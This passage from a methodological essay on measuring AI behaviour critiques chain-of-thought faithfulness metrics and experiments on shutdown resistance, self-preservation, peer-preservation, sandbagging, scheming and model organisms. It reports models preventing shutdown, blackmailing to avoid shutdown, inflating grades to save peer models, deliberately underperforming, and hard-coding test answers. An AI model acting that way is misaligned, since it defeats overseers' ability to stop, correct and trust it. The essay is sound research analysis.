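Some of the FLAN results look wrong. The published figures for three models, from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, are identical to two decimal places on the easy science questions. This is probably a copying or loading error. It makes the exact R² slightly uncertain but doesn't affect the Llama and Pythia figures in the table.

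### Why accuracy changes the score

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a model is right on a share p of questions without reasoning and a share q with it, then

share of matches ≥ p + q − 1

because two right answers to the same question always match. Lanham and colleagues' largest model got 96% of the easy science questions right both ways. Its answers therefore had to match at least 92% of the time, and it could not have scored above 8% for faithfulness however it reasoned.

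Accuracy raises the score even when the two answers have nothing to do with each other. With k options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, independent answers match in

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1)

of cases. With four options, that is 25% for a model that guesses and 81% for a model with 90% accuracy. For Llama 2 70B, the formula predicts 21% matches on the algebra benchmark and 61% on ARC-Challenge. With the options in different orders, Bentham and colleagues observed 24% and 75%, so accuracy alone predicts about 40 of the 51 points between the two benchmarks. Some of the remainder may arise because certain questions are hard both with and without reasoning, which also makes answers match.

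The trend that Lanham and colleagues predicted and found therefore could not validate the metric, because a metric that measured only accuracy would also have rated larger models as less faithful, and more clearly so on easier problems. The rise in matches among the smallest models can come from a bias towards one answer letter, at least in the Pythia family. Bentham and colleagues could not check whether Lanham and colleagues' small models had the same bias, because those models were not public.

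### Might accuracy really reduce faithfulness?

The link could still be genuine. A model that can answer without written steps may write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, as a person might when asked to show the working for 6 × 7. Bentham and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, because it would mean that models' stated reasoning differs from their actual reasoning whenever they solve a task well. They suggest that capable models may have stored the steps in their parameters, so they can reach the same answer with or without writing them down. Matching answers from separate runs with and without written reasoning don't show whether the model relied on the written steps when it produced them.

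More correlations between the metric and accuracy could not show which explanation is right, because both predict them. Researchers need cases in which faithfulness changes while accuracy stays the same, or the reverse. To create the first kind, they could train two copies of a model to be equally accurate, both when they reason and when they don't, but make one copy depend more on the reasoning it writes. A valid metric should give the two copies different scores, while one that measures accuracy should give them the same score.

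For the second, she could use a system like one by Lyu and colleagues, which Lanham and colleagues describe. The model writes a program, and a computer runs it to get the answer, so the written steps produce the answer on easy and hard questions alike. If the model is right 96% of the time both with the program and without it, the metric will still rate the program as at most 8% faithful. A low score on easy questions is therefore poor evidence of unfaithful reasoning, although this doesn't show that the reasoning of capable chatbots is faithful.

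### One answer with two possible reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) held the answer constant in another way, by making two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version has the information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "No". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version.

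They gave one version of the model both explanations and checked which one each metric scored as more faithful. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it scores the more faithful explanation higher, and random ranking gives 0.5. Both explanations share the same question, model and answer, so accuracy cannot account for a difference in score.

The test covered seven metrics on four tasks, with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Four of the metrics came from Lanham and colleagues. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, adding mistakes inserts an error, and filler tokens replace the reasoning with dots, which is close to the comparison with and without reasoning. For these three, a larger shift in the answer's probability counts as more faithful. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning and counts a smaller shift as more faithful. A fifth metric, CC-SHAP,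 checks whether the words in the question that influence the answer also influence the explanation. These are the results for checking facts and for counting objects of a given type:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
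| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No metric was significantly better than 0.5 on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements, but the margins were small and only five were significant. The filler-token metric picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time with Qwen and the unfaithful one 72% of the time with Gemma. A researcher who had validated this metric on Qwen alone would have trusted it on Gemma, where it was usually wrong. Larger Qwen models had the same problem. On the 72-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing scored 0.94 on counting but only 0.40 on analogies.

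The remaining two metrics, which give only a yes-or-no result, scored close to zero throughout because the formula counts a tie as a failure and a yes-or-no metric usually gives both explanations the same result. The filler-tokens metric scored 0.008 on Qwen's facts in its yes-or-no form and 0.82 when it measured the size of the shift. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the graded versions are more useful, but a yes-or-no metric would not score 0.5 by chance.

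All these figures assume that each version of the model used the fact it received. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. They checked the ordering by measuring whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for facts, but in less than half of cases for analogies, so the ordering failed the check on one of the four tasks. CC-SHAP got the highest score of the main comparison, 0.94 with Gemma, on the analogies task, so that score is hard to interpret.

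Even on the other tasks, a probable explanation isn't necessarily the one the model used. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for the analogy and counting tasks, it often left out the supplied facts. A direct check would be to remove the supplied fact and see whether the answer changes.

### A more faithful model and a less faithful one

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared whole models instead of explanations. They treat reasoning as a path from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, and call it unfaithful if information gets from P to A without passing through C. Faithful reasoning should be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (the prompt adds nothing further) and necessary (changing the reasoning changes the answer).

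They measure sufficiency by how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. For necessity, one of their metrics is

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

This is how far the model's answer probabilities shift when the researchers block its access to its own reasoning, so it is similar to the 2023 metric, but graded. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. The reasoning's share of the total sensitivity is a second measure of necessity, and the prompt's share measures the shortcut.

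To validate the metrics, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B hinted questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. They kept only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer. Four judge models then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so they took Qwen to be the more faithful model. The uncertainty metric and both sensitivity metrics ranked Qwen higher, as predicted. KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek significantly higher, and they concluded that it is unreliable on its own.

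The "known" ordering here depends entirely on whether models mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a test measures only whether a model reports one cue. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe the rest of the process accurately, and so be incomplete rather than misleading. The paper also objects that a model can mention a hint that had no effect, but Jia and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping only questions where the answer changed.

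KL-Nec may also be partly defensible. A model can follow a hint and openly admit it without needing the reasoning, because the hint is in the prompt. Blocking the reasoning would then barely change its answer. Jia and colleagues note that sufficiency, completeness and necessity do not always coincide, so a single ordering based on mentions is a doubtful standard for all three.

The successes are also weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Testing many questions can establish that two models differ, but the comparison still covers only two models, which differ in size, training and probably much else. The two sensitivity metrics are shares of the same total, so when one improves the other usually does too. Both also depend on length. If every token mattered equally, 900 tokens of reasoning after a 300-token prompt would account for 75% of the sensitivity, and 2,700 tokens would account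 for 90%. Jia and colleagues report no control for length in this comparison, so a model could rank as more faithful just by writing longer reasoning.

Their training experiments provide better evidence. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, some in the standard way and some with a method that lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to weight updates. The two methods led to similar accuracy, and when the researchers later inserted wrong hints, both kinds of copy followed them about equally often. But the standard copies mentioned the hints less and less as training went on, while the reasoning of the other copies still contained the hint in about 90% of the cases where they followed it. These other copies also scored as more faithful on all the uncertainty and sensitivity metrics. This is close to the contrast missing from the 2023 work, because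 the metrics differed even though accuracy was similar.

In another experiment, on arithmetic with hints, Jia and colleagues tested whether models that mentioned the hint actually used it. They altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how far the answer shifted. With standard training, the copy in the prompt increasingly outweighed the copy in the reasoning. With three of their four alternative methods, the copy in the reasoning had about as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more. This test is a stronger basis for a known ordering than mentions are, because it intervenes on the path that faithfulness concerns, from the reasoning to the answer.

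As of late 2026, researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. Jia and colleagues call their metrics diagnostics, not definitive tests of what happens inside a model, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends reporting several kinds of metric together. Researchers don't entirely agree on the construct either. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful reasoning as a form of consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. A model could meet that standard by predicting its own answers well, without describing how it arrives at them.

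The sensitivity metrics also require a model's weights, which further limits the choice of metric. To study a closed model, outsiders can give its prompt, reasoning and answer to an open model and measure how much the open model's prediction shifts when the reasoning is removed. Jia and colleagues warn that this measures how much the open model needs the reasoning. If the open model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the shift will be small however much the closed model relied on its reasoning. The open model's accuracy is then a nuisance variable, as the studied model's own accuracy was before.

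## Shutdown resistance: one rate, several explanations

A shutdown-resistance rate seems easier to interpret than a faithfulness score because the behaviour can be observed directly. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had language models solve a short series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request for a problem would shut the computer down. The metric is the share of runs in which the model prevented the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs.

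A program can check whether a model prevented the shutdown, so the count needs no judge model or human labels. It's much less clear what construct the 79% measures. It could reflect self-preservation, a tendency to keep running whatever the task is. It could reflect pursuit of the assigned task, if the model removes anything that would stop it from finishing, including the shutdown. Or the model, given two conflicting instructions, may have misjudged which one mattered more to the user.

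### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations fit the 79%, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Self-preservation | Task pursuit | Misread priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown outranks the task | Resistance continues | Resistance continues if finishing matters more to the model than obeying | Resistance disappears |
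| Request the shutdown after the task is finished | Resistance continues | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears |
| Add that the model will never run again | Resistance rises | No change | No change |
| Let the shutdown end the task but not the model | Resistance falls | No change | No change |

The self-preservation column assumes a drive strong enough to override instructions. A weak one would be harder to detect.

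Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the first three changes on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it reports in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
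| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, with the request made after the task | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only runs in which the model prevented the shutdown. Both are operational metrics for the same construct, but their rates aren't directly comparable.

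When Gemini was warned in advance, it always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress in its written reasoning in the non-compliant runs. In 89% of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. The instructions that gave shutdown precedence also worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does.

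With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the clarified message was a compound treatment, like the gender swaps that Yang and colleagues studied. It changed the order of priorities and also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of accepting a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that added instruction.

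A small replication produced a similar result. In a one-week BlueDot project, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, 100 times per condition. With Palisade's prompt, which already told the model to allow the shutdown, o4-mini prevented it in about 15% of runs (interval 8% to 22%), compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, the rate was zero, though with 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so this test doesn't show which change lowered the rate either.

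### Room for a weaker drive

Some simple arithmetic shows what these results leave open. Suppose that a model resists shutdown when

T + S > O

where T is the pull of an unfinished task, S is the pull of staying on, and O is the weight of the instruction to allow shutdown. Let T be 5, and let O be 3 with vague instructions and 9 with clear ones. A model with no self-preservation (S = 0) resists when the instructions are vague, since 5 > 3. It complies when they are clear, since 5 < 9, and after the task is finished, since 0 < 3.

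A model with some self-preservation (S = 1) does the same in all three cases: 6 > 3, 6 < 9 and 1 < 3. Even if the threat of replacement raises S to 3, the model complies with clear instructions, because 8 < 9. The tests therefore show that any self-preservation is too weak to outweigh clear instructions. They can't distinguish a weak drive from none, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that the results are consistent with a mild preference.

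The threat of replacement would have been more informative if tested with the instructions that produced 84% compliance, because the rate could then have risen or fallen. Palisade had run a similar test in 2025, adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested with the warning, as expected if the models were trying to preserve themselves. Palisade's researchers cautioned that the warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

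The rise could also come from how dramatic the sentence is. A control could use a warning that the computer holds the only copy of something else, such as the user's holiday photos. If resistance rose by as much, the threat to the model would not be needed to explain the rise.

Another way to isolate self-preservation is to remove the unfinished task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the test results of an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to upgrade. Each model answered once as the installed system and once as the candidate. Their rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model favoured whichever system it was playing. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

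Random answers would give a rate of 25%, but models would then also vote against their own role 25% of the time, and they did so extremely rarely. So the role clearly affected the answers. However, a model could get the same score by arguing for whichever side the prompt puts it on. Migliarini and colleagues included a neutral role as a control, but this removes both the threat of replacement and the side to argue for. A better control would have the model argue for one of two accounting programs, neither of which is the model itself.

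### What remained in the larger study

Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

The effect of telling models to allow shutdown differed greatly between them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the figures for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nothing in the prompt told them to allow it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, but in only 2% when the message gave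 shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

For o3 and GPT-5, the explanation that the models misread their priorities fits these figures well, since one plain instruction almost eliminated the resistance. Grok 4's 67% is harder to explain that way, because its instructions had already settled whether the task or the shutdown took priority. Task pursuit fits better, although the final 2% shows that a forceful enough instruction could override it.

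Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This was unexpected because developers put standing instructions in the system prompt, and OpenAI trains its models to give these priority over what users write, so placing the instruction there should have made its priority clearer. Neither self-preservation nor task pursuit predicts this result, and the simplest version of the misreading explanation predicts the opposite. The 97% probably comes from one of these system-prompt conditions, because the highest rate Thorstad reports for an instruction in the user's message is 72%.

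Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the experiment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself, although both teams considered their instructions clear. A single "resistance rate under explicit instructions" therefore means little without the instructions used. An average over many versions that ordinary developers might write would be more useful.

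### Knowing what an edit changed

Researchers can use contrast prompts to help choose between explanations only if they know what each edit changed. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, use Palisade's experiment as an example of unclear user intent. They then examine a related case where a model appears to fail a test on purpose. The model reads that it will be deployed only if it scores 50% or less on arithmetic questions, and that its developers will remove some of what it has learned if it scores higher.

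DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning often quoted a sentence in the prompt about wanting to find out whether the model could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made other changes to clarify what the user wanted, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. They concluded that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the low scores.

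The edits don't fully support that conclusion. One version labelled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore. The other moved it into a list of past changes at the bottom of a longer document. Both edits may have clarified the user's intent, but they also made the threat less prominent. A model that cared about being deployed could have started to score well because it no longer paid attention to the consequences. A cleaner test would leave the passage where it was and add one sentence saying the user wants the highest possible score.

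*Why did my model do that?*, a companion piece on methods, describes changing the prompt as by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but also raises the problem of working out what a given change affects. As a simple manipulation check here, the researchers could ask the model after each run what score the user wanted and what would happen if it scored above 50%. The edit should change only the first answer.

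### Is task pursuit any less worrying?

Google DeepMind sees the shutdown results mainly as evidence of accident risk, where ambiguous instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. It distinguishes this from misalignment, where a model pursues its own agenda. If adding a sentence to the prompt eliminates the resistance, developers can include that sentence in their prompts.

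Thorstad's doubts go further because he asks whether the experiment supports fears of an existential catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems, and this was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from Grok 4, and clearer wording could remove resistance. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable when the instructions are in the user's message, but the results with instructions in the system prompt make it less convincing.

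Palisade Research draws a different lesson in its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*. It argues that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore less interruptible. This argument doesn't require self-preservation. If a model prevents a shutdown to finish some maths problems, the person trying to stop it faces the same difficulty as if it were protecting itself.

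The two sides also disagree about what would happen with more capable models. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that preventing shutdown is useful for almost any goal. On this view, the model in the experiment had found this out, and the result with the clarified prompt shows only that obedience currently takes priority over preventing shutdown. Developers could not list every useful but unwanted action in a prompt.

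Another participant replied that this reasoning has a narrow form, in which a model removes an obstacle to the job it has just been given, and a general form, in which training has made it protect itself across all kinds of situations. The results fit instruction-following plus the narrow form, so he no longer counted them as evidence of general self-preservation, though he didn't claim to have ruled it out.

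These positions suggest another test, in which a researcher could replace the explicit instruction about shutdown with a general one, such as "The user's wish to stop or change your work always outranks the work itself", and try it on shutdowns, cancelled orders and withdrawn permissions. If the general instruction works in all three cases, developers don't need to anticipate each unwanted action. If instructions work only when they name the exact action, the commenter's worry is justified, whether or not the model has any drive to survive.

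Palisade's rate measures interruptibility fairly directly, although it covers a single task. It is a weak measure of self-preservation, because an unfinished task and unclear instructions can produce a high rate without it.

### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) removed the task-pursuit explanation in a different way. The researchers had one model evaluate another model's work or manage its files. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told it to protect its peer, but all eight models tested sometimes did, for example by giving the work a higher mark than it deserved. They did so more often when documents showed that the two models had cooperated well in the past, with rates of up to 99%.

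In Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lead researcher Dawn Song said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. Kahn contrasts this with a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, which examined earlier reports of models using blackmail and other covert means to avoid shutdown. This behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed language stressing the model's goal from the prompts. They also found that business prompts rarely contain such language.

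In the peer experiments, a model that only pursued its task would have let its peer be shut down, so task pursuit predicts the opposite of what happened. Misreading remains possible, because a record of successful cooperation has no obvious place in a grading job, and a model may take it as a hint that the relationship is supposed to matter. Gerson and Aditya warn against this kind of implicit nudge.

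Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) objected that the results might reflect the structure of the experiment, that the models might have recognised a simulation, and that the study treated them too much like people. Yujin Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't claim an intrinsic motive. That is a sensible way to use the term, but the paper's abstract also calls peer-preservation a goal that models pursue over the one the user assigned. To support that description, the researchers need to rule out other causes of the outcome. Kahn reports that the paper lists several, including role-playing, patterns from the training data and an overgeneralised idea of harm.

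A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested whether loyalty between AI systems could explain why models protect their peers. It first repeated the original experiments with five models and confirmed the effect of past cooperation in most scenarios. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Models with such loyalty should protect the AI peer more than the human, but the four models tested showed no significant difference.

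This contrast had a good manipulation check. A separate judge model read only the evaluator's report and identified the human as a person in at least 99.8% of runs and the AI peer as an AI in at least 95.7%. The null result does not rule out a moderate preference for AI peers, because with 50 runs per condition, the difference between two rates near 50% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

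The replication makes it more plausible that the models are generally reluctant to harm others, but doesn't establish this. In a third version, a low score could lead to a spreadsheet template with an equally good record being retired. Retiring a template harms nobody, so if the models protected it as often, the explanation would have to be the record of past success or the grading.

The rates were unstable for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The replication's results differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers reran their unchanged experiment, their new results also differed from the published ones. The replicators suspect that Google changed the model behind its interface. A rate for a closed model may therefore describe only the version available on the day of the test.

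### Hypotheses and control conditions

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had anticipated much of this dispute in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee named Nim would learn to sign in sentences. When he recorded and counted every exchange, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

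Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, rest on weak theories and exaggerate their findings. One of their examples is a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests. The researchers told the models either to give wrong answers to dangerous questions or to answer correctly, and the models complied. The comparison had a control condition, but it couldn't distinguish a worrying tendency from ordinary obedience.

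They also object to treating perfect behaviour as the null hypothesis. Models make errors and their outputs vary at random, so some deviation is expected even without a hidden goal. They suggest that the shutdown results may seem alarming largely because of the menacing story. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it also learns that another is better, and nobody would call this a danger to humanity. They regard the conflict between finishing a task and shutting down as formally the same.

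The critics don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they acknowledge that some studies already used good controls. Some of their complaints apply less now. As far as they could see, none of the main studies they discussed had passed peer review, but Palisade's study has since appeared in a journal and the peer-preservation study at a major conference. Palisade Research concedes that behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but not when or why it does so. It plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically.

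*SchemeArena* (2026) uses the kind of design Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It switches an explicit long-term goal and situational pressure on and off separately, giving four combinations. Adding a goal sharply increased scheming, to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested, while adding pressure as well made little further difference. Some scheming occurred even without a goal or pressure, so an explicit goal can't explain all of it. These results support task pursuit as a major cause, at least for fairly old models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

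The dessert comparison also suggests a control for Palisade's original experiment. Partway through the maths problems, the notice could announce that the next request will delete the remaining questions and end the exercise but leave the computer on. The task would be just as unfinished and the instructions just as ambiguous as in the original. If o3 also prevented the deletion about 79% of the time, the original rate would give no reason to infer self-preservation. If it did so in only 30% of runs, the extra resistance to shutdown would need another explanation.

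## Models built to show a known behaviour

Nobody knows how much self-preservation o3 really has, so there is no true value to compare with Palisade's 79%. A researcher can avoid this problem with a known-groups test on a model organism. For example, she can run a sycophancy metric on an ordinary chatbot and on a version she has made to flatter its users. If the flattering version doesn't score clearly higher, something is wrong with the metric or the organism.

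The quickest way to give a model a known behaviour is to write a system prompt telling it how to behave. Training takes more work, but afterwards the model shows the behaviour without any instruction. Either way, the modified and unmodified versions start as the same model, whereas the churchgoers in Thurstone and Chave's test probably differed from the other group in age, family and many other ways. The weakness of both methods is that a system prompt or a round of training can change more than one behaviour.

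### How Bloom computes a rate

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025 for measuring behaviours that lack a ready-made test. The user writes a "seed", a file containing a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts, and settings such as the length of the conversations. Language models then carry out four stages:

1. **Understanding:** a model reads the seed and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
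2. **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. For "delusional sycophancy", one might involve a user who believes he communicates telepathically with his pet.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user, and any software tools the scenario needs, in a conversation with the model under test.
4. **Judgment:** a judge model reads each transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

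The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7:

elicitation rate = (1/n) Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ 7]

If ten transcripts score 2, 3, 9, 7, 1, 6, 8, 2, 6 and 3, the rate is 30%, because only the 9, 7 and 8 count towards it. The two 6s affect the rate no more than the 1 does. Bloom can also report the average score, which is 4.7 here.

Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, so a rate means little without its seed, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the two together. They published rates for 16 models on four behaviours, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Anthropic reports a self-preservation rate of 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates, so they used model organisms to check the tool.

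### Nine quirks out of ten

They wrote system prompts for ten quirks and ran Bloom on each prompted model and its baseline, which was Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each set had 50 conversations, and they repeated each set three times. They hid the quirk prompt from the judge and from the model playing the user. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. These are some of the approximate rates in Anthropic's chart:

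| Quirk | Baseline | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Deferring to users | 0% | 43–45% |
| Hard-coding answers to test cases | 39% | 86–87% |
| Self-promotion (with example transcripts) | 65% | 57% |

Self-promotion was the quirk on which Bloom failed to separate the prompted model from the baseline. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the baseline promoted itself about as often as the prompted model. If they are right, the test was void for this quirk because there was no difference to detect, and the metric's not reporting one would count in its favour.

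But the scenarios may also have made it hard for the baseline model to avoid promoting itself. Bloom's summary of the baseline transcripts describes self-promotion "when explicitly prompted". A model that has to compare itself with a human expert will praise itself somewhat even if it doesn't habitually do so. The review also came after a failure, so to treat successes and failures alike, someone would have to read the transcripts for the nine other quirks just as closely and confirm that the prompted model showed the quirk for which the judge gave it a high score.

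A less obvious weakness of the design is that Gupta and colleagues instructed each organism with the same description of the behaviour that they put in Bloom's seed. The test therefore shows that Bloom can detect a model that follows the description, but not that the description fits the construct. Suppose a seed defines sycophancy as agreeing with the user. The organism will agree with everyone, the judge will score agreement, and the scores will separate the two versions of the model, even though Bloom can't distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement.

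In a better test, different people would write the descriptions for the organism and the evaluator. One person could write "tell people their work is better than it is" for the organism, and another could define sycophancy for Bloom without seeing that instruction. Baek and colleagues took a similar precaution when they withheld their factor loadings from the model that edited their prompts.

The gap between the two versions' scores also depends on the model that plays the user. Gupta and colleagues tried four models in this role for a quirk called "increasing pep", in which the model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Three of them produced a gap of about 6 points between the average scores, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only about 1 point. The organism and the judge were the same each time, so a failed known-groups test can also mean that the conversations did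 not elicit the quirk.

### Agreement with human labels

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They note that they refined the judge's instructions by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, which probably explains part of the Claude models' lead.

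With 40 transcripts, the interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92, so Opus 4.1 is a decent judge of this material. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four for each. The researchers chose them from across the whole range of scores, which made a high correlation easier to reach because many were clear cases. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. Gupta and colleagues care most about this agreement for a metric with a cut-off, but a mild version of a behaviour is likely to score in the middle, where agreement was less consistent.

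### One model with five system prompts

Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientists' real requests, three judge models ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order. The paper points out that such a panel can still be consistently wrong about how good the runs are. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, make the stronger point that if all the judges share a bias, they can agree closely on a meaningless signal.

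Their study scores chatbots on emotional support, using a rubric with seven dimensions such as restraint in giving advice. To test for a shared bias, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five different system prompts, chosen so that the rubric ought to rank the resulting versions in a known way. Each version had ten conversations with a simulated user, on subjects such as grief and burnout. This table gives the average scores for reflecting the user's feelings accurately, on a scale from 1 to 10:

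| Version | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | Do well on every dimension of the rubric | 9.4 |
| Sycophantic | Agree effusively and give advice in every reply | 8.5 |
| Advice-pusher | Always list at least three things to do | 5.4 |
| Flat | Give encyclopedic information without empathy | 2.4 |
| Refusal-only | Decline and refer the user to a professional | 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues predicted that the gold standard would come first on all seven dimensions, and it did. They call this result nearly tautological, because the prompt specified exactly the qualities that score well on the rubric. They put more weight on 16 predictions about how the other versions would rank on particular dimensions. One was that the three versions that engage with the user would reflect feelings better than the flat and refusal-only ones. Thirteen of the 16 predictions held. If the predictions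 were independent, guessing would get at least 13 right only about 1% of the time.

The confirmed predictions weren't independent, however. A judge that gave each reply a single score for warmth and engagement, and repeated it on all seven dimensions, would rank the versions in the table's order on every dimension. That order satisfies the confirmed predictions that Huang and colleagues describe, which concern advice, feelings, memory for what the user said and attention to changes in mood.

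It would also fail where the rubric failed. All three misses concerned the refusal-only version. Huang and colleagues had expected it to score well on restraint, because it never gives advice, and on safety, because it names a crisis line in every reply. It scored 2.0 on restraint and 2.1 on safety. They explain that the rubric gives low marks to referrals that come across as deflection, and they count the misses as a sign of validity. The explanation is plausible, since a user who keeps getting the same three sentences isn't receiving support. But a high score would have confirmed the prediction, so if a low one also counts as evidence for the rubric, these predictions couldn't have failed.

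The flat version scored 8.5 for safety and only 2.4 for reflecting feelings, which is evidence against the scores all coming from a single impression. However, when Huang and colleagues scored 49 ordinary models, a single component accounted for 87% of the variation in the seven dimensions. That may be because better models really are better at everything, but the rubric's seven dimensions are evidently much less distinct in ordinary use than their names suggest.

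Another score is odd, although it contradicted no prediction. The sycophantic version was instructed to give advice in every reply and show no restraint, yet it scored 7.0 for restraint. Either the model did not follow that part of its prompt or the judge missed the advice. Counting the replies that contain unrequested advice would show which. Huang and colleagues did such a count for ordinary models, and it correlated with the restraint score at only −0.34.

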